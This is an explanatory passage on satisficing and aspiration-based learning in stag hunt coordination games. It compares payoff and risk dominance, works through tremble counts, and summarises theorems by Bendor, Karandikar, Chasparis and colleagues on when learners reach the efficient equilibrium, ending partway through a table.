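# Satisficing and aspiration-based learning in stag hunt coordination games

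## The stag hunt, two ways to rank its equilibria, and satisficing

In game theory, the stag hunt is a two-player game in which each player hunts either stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, so a player who tries it alone gets nothing. A hare is a smaller meal, but one hunter can catch it alone. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about a deer hunter who leaves his post to chase a passing hare. Brian Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row. The modern examples in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) include bank runs and technologies that are worth adopting only once enough other people adopt them too.

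Both hunters in a stag hunt do best by sharing a stag, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. When people or machines play such a game many times, the outcome they settle on depends on how they learn. Much of the theory assumes that they choose the action with the highest payoff given what they expect others to do. Another tradition, going back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, assumes that they satisfice, meaning that they keep an action while its payoff meets an aspiration level and try another when it does not.

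### Three stag hunts

In each of the three versions below, two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and two hare hunters get 3 each. The versions differ only in what a hare hunter gets when the partner hunts stag.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | Stag | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |

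In Game B, which Skyrms uses, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. In Game C, the hare hunter does slightly better when the partner hunts stag, perhaps because there is less competition for the hares. In Game A, the hare hunter does better when the partner also hunts hare, as if the two drove hares towards each other. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) uses Game A as its first example of a coordination game.

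In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If both players hunt stag, each gets 4, and a player who switched alone would get 2, 3 or 3.5, depending on the game. If both hunt hare, each gets 3, and a player who switched alone would get 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria in all three games. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter can raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by switching, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. There is also a third equilibrium in which both players randomise, but the smallest shift in either player's odds gives the other a reason to abandon it. It matters here only as the boundary between the other two.

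### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In their 1988 theory of how players select among equilibria, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two ways to rank equilibria that give different results for the stag hunt. Under the first, an equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Both-stag is payoff-dominant in Games A, B and C because it gives each player 4, while both-hare gives each player 3.

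The other ranking, risk dominance, takes into account doubt about what the partner will do. Suppose a player thinks the partner will choose stag with probability p. Hunting stag then earns 4p on average, and hunting hare earns hp + 3(1 − p), where h is the payoff to hare against stag. Stag is the better choice only when p is above the threshold 3/(7 − h). In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner equally likely to choose either action, so the stag equilibrium is risk-dominant only if this threshold is below one half.

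| | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a stag-hunting partner above which stag is better | 0.6 | 0.75 | 6/7 (about 0.86) |
| Average payoff of stag against a 50-50 partner | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average payoff of hare against a 50-50 partner | 2.5 | 3 | 3.25 |

Hare is risk-dominant in all three games, narrowly in A and by a wide margin in C, because a player loses more by deviating alone from both-hare than from both-stag. A player who deviates from both-hare always loses 3, while one who deviates from both-stag loses 2 in Game A, 1 in Game B and 0.5 in Game C. The smaller the loss from deviating from both-stag, the more confident a player must be that its partner will hunt stag to choose stag itself.

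The same thresholds also give the largest probability of a hare-hunting partner at which stag is still the best choice, which Dal Bó and colleagues call the size of stag's basin of attraction. It is 0.4 in Game A, 0.25 in Game B and 1/7 in Game C. Risk dominance depends only on whether this size is above or below one half. In laboratory experiments, the size itself tracks how often people choose stag more closely than risk dominance does.

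Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two rankings conflict, arguing that rational players can rely on one another to see their common interest. But each player has to act on that reliance before anyone has justified it. Skyrms says that the players need a measure of trust, and that the usual theory of rational choice explains little about how two hare hunters might come to have it. Each would have to change their mind about the other, and the theory gives no reason why they would. This is one reason to study how players learn from experience.

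### Choosing what is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon observed that the standard theory requires people to value every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know what each option leads to, or at least attach probabilities. He saw no evidence that people carry out these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a cruder procedure in which people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look through the options one after another, and take the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level is the dividing line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes.

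Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would then both be satisfactory, though any sensible seller prefers the second. Simon answered this objection by pointing out that offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. He showed that the best acceptance price in that situation equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting the best prices from tomorrow on. But the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers to compute it. A seller without that information can start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that Simon used the word "satisfice" for settling in this way, and that he thought people do it because information is costly and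 the consequences of many decisions are unknowable.

Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. This aspiration adaptation keeps a satisficer from searching forever, because repeated failure lowers the standard until some option meets it. Simon also allowed that a satisficer might respond to failure by searching more widely for new options. A player in a stag hunt has only two actions and soon runs out of new ones to try, so what adjusts is mostly the aspiration level.

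In a repeated game, satisficing becomes the rule "win-stay, lose-shift". After each round, an agent repeats its action if its payoff was at or above its aspiration level, and switches if it was below. In the version that Chasparis and colleagues study, an agent whose payoff falls short switches only with some probability, which grows with the size of the shortfall, and the aspiration level is an average of past payoffs that gives less weight to older ones.

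Win-stay, lose-shift became widely known through the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of strategies under mutation and selection in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). To their surprise, the rule did better than tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and had been the standard model of reciprocity. Their version amounts to an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The finding is encouraging for satisficers in general but settles little about stag hunts, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the difficulty is reaching it.

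A stag hunt also differs from Simon's house sale because the other player is part of the environment. The offers a seller receives do not depend on how the seller responds to them, but an agent that shifts in a stag hunt changes its partner's payoff and perhaps its partner's satisfaction. Suppose a hare hunter has an aspiration level of 3 and its partner switches to stag. In Game A the hare hunter's payoff falls to 2, so it shifts. It still gets 3 in Game B and gets 3.5 in Game C, so in both games it stays with hare.

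### What each kind of learner has to know

A best-reply learner chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given what it believes others will do. It needs its own payoff table and some basis for that belief, normally a record of what others have done. A satisficer needs its last action, the payoff that followed and an aspiration level, but it need not know that it has a partner.

This matters in practice for Chasparis and colleagues, whose applications include wireless networks in which each node has to decide which links to keep. A node can measure how well its current links perform, but it often has no formula for what other links would yield, so it cannot work out a best reply. The other nodes are also adapting, so an action that worked before may stop working. Satisficing is designed to work without such a formula. It is less clear whether it copes with the other nodes' changes,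 since a satisficer reacts to a partner's passing mistake exactly as it would to a lasting change.

The two learners also respond to different features of a game, as a small change to Game A shows. If we subtract 2 from both payoffs a player can get against a stag-hunting partner, two stag hunters get 2 each and hare against stag gives 0. The difference between stag and hare is unchanged whatever the partner does, so the threshold is still 0.6 and a best-reply learner behaves exactly as before. But both-hare, at 3 each, now gives more than both-stag. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 3 would be satisfied with a shared stag in the original game but not in the altered one. Best replies and risk dominance depend only on the payoff gaps between a player's own options, while a satisficer responds to how much it actually receives, which is also what payoff dominance measures. This gives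 some reason to hope that satisficers will favour stag, though it is far from a proof.

### Trembles and the best-reply benchmark

When best-reply learners meet one another at random and never make mistakes, where they end up depends on where they start. Skyrms notes that in Game B, a group moves to all stag if more than 75 percent hunt stag, and to all hare if less than 75 percent do. Once everyone hunts hare, no one has a reason to switch. The same holds for any process in which actions that do better than average spread and the rest become less common.

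Two papers published in 1993 added trembles, which are rare random changes in what an agent does, to models of learning in games. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, a finite population shifts towards whichever strategy is currently more successful, while trembles, called mutations, keep disturbing it. In Peyton Young's model, agents choose a best reply to incomplete information about past play, and occasionally err. Enough trembles at once can push a group from either equilibrium to the other, so no state is permanent. A state is stochastically stable if the group's long-run share of time in it stays above zero as trembles become vanishingly rare. In a two-by-two game such as the stag hunt, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

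An example with ten agents playing Game A shows why. Suppose that in each period every agent independently switches its action by mistake with a small probability ε. The agents then revise one at a time, in random order, until no one wants to change. Each agent prefers stag when the share of stag hunters among the other nine is above the threshold of 0.6, which means at least six of them.

If everyone starts on hare, five mistakes are not enough to move the group to stag, because no agent sees more than five stag hunters among the others, and those who switched by mistake return to hare. It takes six mistakes in the same period before the four remaining hare hunters each see six stag hunters and prefer to join them. If everyone starts on stag, the seven remaining stag hunters each still see six others after three mistakes and keep hunting stag, but after a fourth mistake each remaining stag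 hunter sees only five others and prefers hare. Both cases lead to the same state, with six agents on stag and four on hare, and the first agent to revise determines which way the group moves. With probability 0.4, that agent is a hare hunter, who will switch to stag.

For small ε, the chance that the group moves from stag to hare in a given period is therefore about 126ε⁴, and the chance that it moves from hare to stag is about 84ε⁶. In the long run, the group spends about (2/3)ε² as much time on stag as on hare. If ε is one in a hundred, the group is on stag in less than one period in ten thousand. This share goes to zero as ε shrinks, so all-hare is the only stochastically stable state.

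The imbalance is larger in the other games. The move to stag takes seven mistakes in Game B and the move back takes three, while in Game C they take eight and two. The imbalance also grows with group size. In Game A with a hundred agents, the move to stag takes about sixty simultaneous mistakes and the move back about forty.

The weight this benchmark deserves depends partly on how long one is willing to wait. With ten agents and ε at one in a hundred, a group hunting stag in Game A keeps doing so for around 800,000 periods on average, and a group hunting hare for about 12 billion. Any real group of that kind would stay where it began. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Glenn Ellison with pointing out in 1993 how long such waits can be, and notes that they can be shorter when a population moves mainly between states that are close together. The paper also recalls an objection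 by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who proved that any stable state can be selected if the error rates are chosen suitably. The count of six against four therefore determines which equilibrium is selected only if mistakes are about equally likely in both.

In this calculation, best replies undo any disturbance that falls short of the threshold, so mistakes alone must carry the group across it. A satisficer instead reacts only to its own payoff. A single partner's deviation can push that payoff below the satisficer's aspiration level, and its reaction may then do the same to another player. The number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium could therefore be quite different under satisficing, which raises the question of whether the group would still end up hunting hare.

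## Two learners with fixed aspirations

For a pair of satisficers, the number of trembles needed to leave each equilibrium depends on what a hare hunter gets when its partner switches to stag. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, proved that if the switch lowers the hare hunter's payoff, as in Game A, only both-stag lasts in the long run. If the switch raises that payoff, as in Game C, either outcome can last, and the players' aspiration levels determine which one does.

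The same two players meet in every round. Each has a probability of hunting stag, which changes with experience. A player becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff was above its aspiration level, and less likely if the payoff was below it. If the payoff equals the aspiration level, the probability doesn't change.

The rule comes from psychology, where Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a model of this kind in 1955. In Bush-Mosteller learning with two actions, the player's new probability of choosing the action just taken is a weighted average of the old probability and 1 after a success, or of the old probability and 0 after a failure. With equal weights, a player who hunts stag with probability 50 percent raises that probability to 75 percent after a success with stag and lowers it to 25 percent after a failure. Win-stay, lose-shift is the extreme case in which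 all the weight falls on the 1 or the 0.

Bendor and colleagues cite experiments by Mookherjee and Sopher as partial support for the model. In games where one player's gain was the other's loss, this kind of learning fitted play well when players knew neither the payoff table nor their opponents' choices. When they knew both and the game offered many actions, models in which players form beliefs about their opponents fitted better.

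### Aspirations that match earnings

Aspiration levels stay fixed during play. Psychological evidence suggests that people's aspirations do adapt, though more slowly than their behaviour. Bendor and colleagues ask which aspiration levels would need no adjusting, rather than modelling the adjustment. Their consistency condition requires each player's aspiration level to equal the average payoff that player ends up earning when both players learn with those aspirations. If two players in Game A aspire to 3.5 and end up hunting stag in every round, they earn 4, so an aspiration level of 3.5 fails the condition, while 4 would meet it.

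On its own, the condition excludes almost no outcomes. Two players who aspire to 3 and are certain to hunt hare get exactly 3 in every round, so they never change. In Game A, even a lone stag hunter who aspires to 0 could continue indefinitely beside a hare hunter who aspires to 2. The model adds trembles to exclude outcomes that persist only because nothing disturbs them. In each round, with a small probability, a player discards what it has learned and draws a new probability of hunting stag at random. A tremble can represent a player forgetting the past, experimenting, or being replaced by a newcomer.

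With trembles, the pair's long-run behaviour depends on its aspiration levels but no longer on its initial actions. An outcome survives if, as trembles become vanishingly rare, the pair spends almost all its time there and the resulting average payoffs equal the aspiration levels. Bendor and colleagues call this an equilibrium with nearly consistent aspirations. A stricter version also requires average payoffs to equal aspirations while trembles still occur.

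### What happens between trembles

Suppose first that there are no trembles, that both players have the same aspiration level, and that no payoff equals it. If some outcome gives both players a payoff above their aspiration level, they eventually reach such an outcome and repeat it forever. In all three stag hunts, both-stag is the only such outcome when the aspiration level is between 3 and 4.

The proof depends on how quickly a successful action becomes more likely. Suppose two players aspire to 3.8, each starts with a 50 percent chance of hunting stag, and each success halves the gap between the chosen action's probability and 1. The chance that both hunt stag in the first round is 1/4. If they do, each player's probability of hunting stag rises to 75 percent, so the chance that both hunt it again is 9/16, and the chance of a third time after that is 49/64. These chances approach 1 so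 quickly that the product of all of them is still about 0.08, so about 8 percent of such pairs hunt stag together from the first round and never stop. The other pairs stop at some point, but they keep getting new chances to start a run, and eventually one run continues forever.

An aspiration level below 3 makes both-hare satisfactory as well. Without trembles, the pair can then settle on either outcome, depending on its starting probabilities and chance. With trembles, which outcome lasts depends on how easily a tremble dislodges each one.

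### Counting the trembles

Theorem 7.2 covers games like A and C, in which a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter's payoff changes when its partner switches from hare to stag. If the hare hunter then gets less than when both hunt hare, the only equilibrium with nearly consistent aspirations gives both players the payoff from hunting stag together. If the hare hunter gets more, there are two such equilibria, one with the both-stag payoff and one with the both-hare payoff.

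Both-stag survives in either case. When both players aspire to 4, every other outcome leaves both of them dissatisfied, so they keep changing actions until they hunt stag together and earn 4.

Both-hare could survive only at an aspiration level of 3, which is exactly what it gives each player. A shared stag also satisfies both players at that level, so neither outcome ends without a tremble. In Game C, one tremble is enough to end both-stag, because the player that trembles to hare gets 3.5 and is satisfied, while its partner gets 0 and moves towards hare. If a player trembles from hare to stag, it gets 0 and moves back, while its partner gets 3.5 and has no reason to move. Leaving both-hare therefore requires both players to tremble, close enough together that they hunt stag in the same round.

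If each player trembles in one round out of 100, at least one of them trembles about every 50 rounds, but both tremble in the same round only about once in 10,000. This imbalance grows as trembles become rarer, so the pair ends up spending nearly all its time on both-hare, where it earns the 3 it aspired to.

In Game A, a hare hunter whose partner trembles to stag gets only 2, so it begins to try stag. If the partner is still hunting stag at that point, both get 4 and both become more likely to keep hunting stag. One tremble is now enough to move the pair out of both-hare, just as it is for both-stag. However rare trembles become, the pair keeps dividing its time between the two outcomes, and its average payoff is above 3. An aspiration level of 3 is therefore inconsistent, and both-hare does not survive.

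This argument works only if the player that trembled keeps hunting stag for a while even though it is getting 0. Bendor and colleagues therefore assume inertia, meaning that in any round a player may leave its probabilities unchanged whatever it earned. Under strict win-stay, lose-shift, which has no inertia, one tremble in Game A would leave both players dissatisfied, and both would shift. The stag hunter and the hare hunter would then swap roles every round until another tremble interrupted them. The efficient result in Game A thus depends on players being somewhat slow to react.

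### The textbook stag hunt

Game B, where a hare is always worth 3, lies exactly on the boundary between the two cases, which the theorem excludes for simplicity. The same count is possible there, but the result below is derived from the model and is not part of the published theorem.

Suppose again that both players aspire to 3. If both are playing hare and one trembles to stag, it gets 0 and moves back towards hare. Its partner still gets the 3 it aspires to and has no reason to switch, so both players must tremble for play to leave both-hare. If both are playing stag and one trembles to hare, it gets 3 and stays there. Its partner gets 0 and soon switches to hare too, so one tremble is enough to end both-stag.

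| With both players aspiring to 3 | Game A | Game B (derived) | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trembles needed to leave both-stag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trembles needed to leave both-hare | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Where the pair spends its time when trembles are very rare | Divided between both outcomes | Both-hare | Both-hare |
| Average payoff | Above 3 | 3 | 3 |

Game B therefore behaves like Game C, and both outcomes survive. The result does not depend on the exact tie, because an aspiration level slightly below 3 gives the same count. Only the efficient outcome survives in Game A, because a partner's switch to stag lowers the hare hunter's payoff and leads it to try something else. In the standard stag hunt, a hare hunter's payoff does not depend on its partner's action, so the partner's switch does not have this effect.

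This condition has little to do with risk dominance. Hare is risk-dominant in Game A, yet both-hare cannot last there. Bendor and colleagues point out that both-hare can also last when stag is risk-dominant. Suppose we raise the payoff for a shared stag in Game C from 4 to 7. Against a partner equally likely to choose either action, stag now earns 3.5 on average and hare 3.25, so both-stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The best-reply models with trembles would select it. But two satisficers who aspire to 3 still need two trembles to leave both-hare and one to leave both-stag, so they can remain on hare.

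### Low and high aspirations

Extending the count to other aspiration levels shows how much the outcome depends on the consistency condition. The table gives the outcome when both players have the same fixed aspiration level and trembles are very rare. It omits exact boundary values.

| Fixed aspiration level | Game A | Games B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 2 | Both-hare | Both-hare |
| Between 2 and 3 | Divided between both outcomes | Both-hare |
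| Between 3 and 4 | Both-stag | Both-stag |
| Above 4 | The pair never settles | The pair never settles |

Players with low enough aspirations end up hunting hare even in Game A. At an aspiration level of 1, for example, a hare hunter whose partner switches to stag gets 2 and remains satisfied. The theorem rules this case out because the pair would earn 3 while aspiring to 1, and would presumably come to expect more. In Games B and C, a pair used to earning 3 has no reason to revise its aspirations. Players in these games end up hunting stag if they start out expecting slightly more than 3, but stay with hare if they expect 3 or less.

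Michael Macy and Andreas Flache simulated similar learners in 2002. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated their model and added mathematical results. In the model, two players with the same payoffs, aspiration level and learning rate repeatedly play a stag hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, a game in which each player wants to be the only one to defect. Each player divides the difference between its payoff and its aspiration level by the largest such difference the game allows. The result, multiplied by the learning rate, determines how far the player's probabilities move.

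In Izquierdo and colleagues' example of a stag hunt, players who hunt stag together get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 3 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter, so hare does better against stag than against hare, as in Game C. With an aspiration level of 0.5, both equilibria satisfy both players and so reinforce themselves. If each player starts with a 50 percent chance of hunting stag, the expected change in that probability is exactly zero, but this balance is unstable, and a few early rounds can tip the pair towards either equilibrium.

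With an aspiration level of 2, the outcome no longer depends on luck. Both-hare yields only 1, which leaves both players dissatisfied, and only both-stag satisfies them both. Izquierdo and colleagues report that in such cases the pair converges to cooperation, here both-stag, with probability 1. If aspirations are above 4, no outcome can satisfy both players and the pair never locks in. Macy and Flache concluded that lasting cooperation is achievable only within a narrow range of aspiration levels.

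They also let aspirations follow the payoffs received, and found that this made cooperation less stable and defection more stable. A pair that has hunted stag for a long time gets used to the payoff of 4, so each further success adds little to the habit and a lapse disappoints the players more. A pair that keeps hunting hare also gets used to its payoff and becomes less inclined to try anything else.

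### How long it takes

Convergence with probability 1 can take too long to matter in practice. Izquierdo and colleagues show this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperation is the only mutually satisfactory outcome. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of two learning rates. Nearly every pair was almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds when the learning rate was one half, but at one sixteenth, most players were still cooperating only about 37 percent of the time after more than two million rounds.

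Slow learners get stuck because successes and failures cancel out on average. In the illustrative stag hunt with an aspiration level of 2, suppose each player hunts stag with probability p and the learning rate is l. The expected change in p in one round is then (l/2)(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is between one half and 1. Slow learners therefore drift towards 50 percent and hover there. To escape, they need an unusually long run of rounds in which both hunt stag. The smaller each step is, the longer that run must be, so fast learners need only a few such rounds.

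Slow learners can instead have the advantage when hare is satisfactory too. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates pairs with no aspiration level in a stag hunt where hare pays the same whatever the partner does, as in Game B. Each player becomes more likely to repeat an action in proportion to the total payoff it has received from that action, divided by the number of all rounds played. When a shared stag was worth four times as much as a hare, the fastest learners ended up on stag about half the time. At one tenth of that learning rate, pairs did so about 90 percent of the time. Since no payoff counts as a failure here, fast learners can settle on hare before they have shared a stag often enough to learn its value, while slow learners keep trying both actions for longer.

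Mistakes also helped the fast learners, especially when each player took the wrong action 20 to 30 percent of the time. This is consistent with the tremble counts, which concern rare disturbances over a very long time, because mistakes this frequent are a form of exploration in the early rounds. In Game B, the stag is worth only a third more than the hare, so fast learners would find the stag less often than they did in these simulations.

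Rare mistakes harmed cooperation when Izquierdo and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with low aspirations, in which mutual defection paid 1 and both players aspired to 0.5. Without mistakes, about 70 percent of pairs that started out 90 percent likely to cooperate settled on cooperation. With mistakes, such pairs drifted towards defection over time. One mistaken defection could disturb mutual cooperation, while a player who cooperated by mistake while the other defected got 0 and became even more inclined to defect. The same imbalance arises in any stag hunt in which hare always pays more than the aspiration level.

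### Where the argument stops working

Bendor and colleagues call for tests of other forms of satisficing, since a player might, for instance, judge an action by its whole record instead of its latest payoff. Yi (2014), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, studied satisficers who do something close to this, keeping a running valuation of their current action. They abandon the action only when both that valuation and the latest payoff fall below their satisficing level, which they then revise. In the stag hunt, such players end up either both hunting stag or both hunting hare, depending on their past play. A satisficer that gives one bad round less weight is also less likely to respond to a partner's brief switch to stag.

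Bendor and colleagues expect the same weakness in any learner that weights the distant past as heavily as the present. Such a learner reacts only slightly when its partner deviates, but their argument for cooperation depends on large reactions. They restrict their conclusions to small groups of players who act mainly on their latest experience.

Adding players weakens cooperation in two ways. Each player's deviation has less effect on everyone else's payoffs, so the others react less. After cooperation breaks down, more players also have to return to it at the same time, which becomes exponentially harder as their number grows. With a continuum of players, where no individual has a measurable effect on the others, Bendor and colleagues conclude that cooperation is impossible and that long-run play must be a Nash equilibrium. That does not rule out everyone hunting stag, which is a Nash equilibrium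 of the stag hunt. But in a continuum, a single player's switch to stag no longer lowers anyone else's payoff, even in Game A, so one tremble can no longer start a move away from hare.

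## Aspirations that follow past earnings

Bendor and colleagues required aspirations to match average earnings but did not model how aspirations reach that level. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) modelled this adjustment in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*.

In a model by Karandikar and colleagues, two satisficers repeat a two-by-two game. After every round, each player's aspiration level moves part of the way towards the payoff just received. Occasionally, a random tremble also shifts the aspiration level, rather than the action. If aspirations move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. This result covers the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as games of coordination and common interest.

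Pazgal (1995) had earlier found a similar result for games of mutual interest, in which satisficers with high enough initial aspirations reach the payoff-dominant outcome with probability close to one. When trembles keep disturbing aspirations, the starting level eventually stops mattering, and the speed at which aspirations adjust becomes important.

### The algorithm in full

Chasparis and colleagues extended the model to any finite number of agents and actions, and repaired a step in its proof. In each round, every agent does the following:

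1. It plays its current action and receives a payoff u.
2. It compares u with its aspiration level ρ. If u is at least ρ, it will repeat the action. Otherwise it switches with probability c(ρ − u), up to a maximum of 1 − h. An agent with several other actions picks one of them at random.
3. It changes its aspiration level to ρ + ε(u − ρ). With probability λ it also adds a random number between −ζ and ζ. If the result falls outside fixed bounds, which lie just beyond the lowest and highest payoffs in the game, the agent uses the nearest bound.

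| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the network simulation described below |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Step size: the share of the gap between payoff and aspiration that closes each round | 0.001 |
| λ | Probability that an agent's aspiration level trembles in a given round | 0.001 |
| ζ | Largest possible tremble | 0.01 |
| c | Increase in the switching probability per unit of shortfall | 0.2 |
| h | Smallest probability of repeating an action, however bad the payoff | 0.01 |

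The step size determines how long past payoffs influence an agent's aspiration level. Suppose an agent aspires to 4 and now gets 3 from hare in every round. At a step size of 0.01, its aspiration level takes about 69 rounds to fall halfway, to 3.5, and about 229 rounds to reach 3.1. At 0.001, both take about ten times as long.

### One disturbance in Game A

The figures in this example are calculated from the algorithm with c at 0.2, a step size of 0.01 and trembles of at most 0.05. Suppose two agents have hunted hare long enough to aspire to exactly 3, and a tremble raises one agent's aspiration level to 3.05. Hare still pays 3, which is now slightly too little for this agent, so it switches to stag with a probability of 1 percent per round at first. That probability shrinks as the aspiration level drifts back to 3, but the agent has about a 63 percent chance of trying stag at some point.

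When it does, it gets 0, about 3 less than it aspires to, so it goes back to hare with probability 0.6. Its partner's payoff drops from 3 to 2, so the partner tries stag with probability 0.2. In the next round, they share a stag if the first agent stays and the partner switches (0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent), and they return to both-hare if the first agent switches and the partner stays (0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent). Otherwise, one agent is on stag and the other on hare, and they face nearly the same odds again. The chance that they share a stag before they return to both-hare is therefore 8/56, or one in seven.

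When two agents who aspire to about 3 hunt stag together, each receives 4. Both are satisfied, so they keep hunting stag, and their aspirations rise to 4. A single tremble of 0.05 therefore has roughly a 9 percent chance of ending both-hare play, at least until the next disturbance.

Suppose the agents are hunting stag together and aspire to 4, and a tremble leads one of them to try hare. It gets 2 and its partner gets 0. Both payoffs are far below their aspirations, so both agents are likely to be hunting hare soon. Hare then pays each of them only 3 while they still aspire to nearly 4, so each leaves hare with a probability of about 20 percent per round, and both leave in the same round with a probability of 4 percent. When one is hunting stag and the other hare, the chance that they hunt stag together in the next round is 8 percent. Once they do so with aspirations below 4, they stay with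 stag. To settle on hare, they would have to fail to hunt stag together for many dozens of rounds, until their aspirations had fallen close to 3.

How often that happens depends heavily on the step size. The table gives rough values from a calculation that assumes the two aspirations fall together. The last column also assumes that trembles are very rare.

| Step size | Rounds for an aspiration to fall from 4 to 3.5 on hare | Chance that a pair which has left both-stag settles on both-hare | Long-run share of time on both-stag |
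|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | About 3 in 4 | About one sixth |
| 0.01 | 69 | About 1 in 20 | About three quarters |
| 0.005 | 138 | About 1 in 400 | About 98 percent |
| 0.001 | 693 | Less than 1 in a trillion | Almost 100 percent |

Slow updating protects both-stag because the agents keep expecting a payoff of 4 long enough to return to stag together. It does not protect both-hare in the same way, since agents who expect 3 are satisfied with 4. It even makes both-hare easier to leave, because after a random tremble raises an agent's aspiration, the agent stays dissatisfied for longer and usually tries stag several times.

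Fast updating reverses the advantage, which may be part of why Macy and Flache found that adapting aspirations made cooperation less stable.

Slow updating is not enough to sustain stag without some reluctance to switch. Suppose two agents in Game A are both playing stag and one moves to hare. Under strict win-stay, lose-shift, they then swap actions every round, as they would with fixed aspirations. But their aspirations now fall from 4 towards 1, the average of the 0 and 2 that each agent earns in turn. At a step size of 0.01, aspirations drop below 2 after about 110 rounds. The agent on hare then accepts its 2 and stays, while the agent on stag switches to hare. Both now earn 3, which exceeds their aspirations, so they remain on hare. A tremble from both-hare leads back there in the same way, so under the strict rule agents settle on hare even in Game A, however slowly aspirations move.

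This fits the more pessimistic conclusion of *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998), which studied aspirations that change through learning or selection while players follow strict win-stay, lose-shift. Its results for two-by-two games suggest that in many social interactions, rules based only on a player's own payoff cannot produce efficient play.

### The two theorems and the order of their limits

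The first theorem in Chasparis and colleagues concerns what happens when the step size is fixed and trembles become ever rarer. The agents then spend almost all their time in states where each one repeats a single action and aspires to the payoff it gets from that action. Game A has four such states. Two are the familiar equilibria, with aspirations of 4 and 3. In the other two, one agent hunts stag alone and has come to accept a payoff of 0, while the other hunts hare and aspires to 2.

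The theorem also shows how to compute the share of time in each state, using a simpler process. The process starts in one of the states, exactly one agent trembles, the agents learn undisturbed until they settle into a state, and the cycle repeats. The long-run shares in this process equal those in the original one. Trembles that hit two agents at once become too rare to matter, so it was enough to follow a single disturbance in Game A.

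The proof by Karandikar and colleagues needed repair at this step. It assumed that when exactly one agent trembles, the probability of landing in any given set of states changes only gradually with the starting point. This assumption, called the strong Feller property, fails here because an agent that does not tremble updates its aspiration level by a fixed formula. A tiny change in where that agent starts can therefore switch the probability that it lands in a set between zero and one. Chasparis and colleagues reached the same conclusion without the assumption.

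The second theorem shows that, in a class of coordination games, the share of time spent outside the desired outcomes shrinks to zero as the step size does. In the words of the paper's abstract, the frequency of efficient play "can be made arbitrarily large". It can exceed any target below 100 percent, such as 99 percent, if the step size is small enough and trembles are rare enough for that step size. A particular step size may fall well short of the target, such as 0.01 in the table above, which gives three quarters.

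The theorem takes its limits in a specific order. Time goes to infinity first, then the tremble probability goes to zero, and then the step size goes to zero. The time between trembles therefore has to be long compared with the agents' memory. At a step size of 0.01, an aspiration level takes a few hundred rounds to recover from a disturbance, so the theorem describes agents whose trembles come thousands of rounds apart.

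Trembles must also be small. If an agent's aspirations jumped far above 4, even a shared stag would leave it dissatisfied for a long time, while its partner's aspirations sank. For Game A, the proof limits the size of trembles to 1/16, which is the square of the gap between the best and second-best payoffs (4 and 3), divided by four times the gap between the best and worst payoffs (4 and 0).

### Which stag hunts the guarantee covers

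The efficiency theorem applies to games that meet three conditions, which depend on the desired outcome. Here, that outcome is for both agents to hunt stag.

The theorem requires the strict form of condition (a), in which the desired outcome gives every agent a higher payoff than any other outcome does. This holds in Games A, B and C, where 4 is the highest payoff. Condition (b) is that from every outcome that is neither desired nor a Nash equilibrium, some agent can gain by switching without making anyone else worse off. This also holds in all three games, because when one agent hunts stag and the other hare, the hare hunter can switch to stag, which gives both of them 4.

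Condition (c) concerns the remaining equilibria, here both-hare. Agents must be able to leave such an equilibrium one at a time, with each departure pushing the payoffs of everyone who has left, and of the next agent to leave, below their equilibrium levels. With two agents, one agent's switch to stag must give both of them strictly less than the 3 each earned at both-hare.

| After one agent leaves both-hare | Game A | Game B | Game C |
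|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to the agent that switched to stag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
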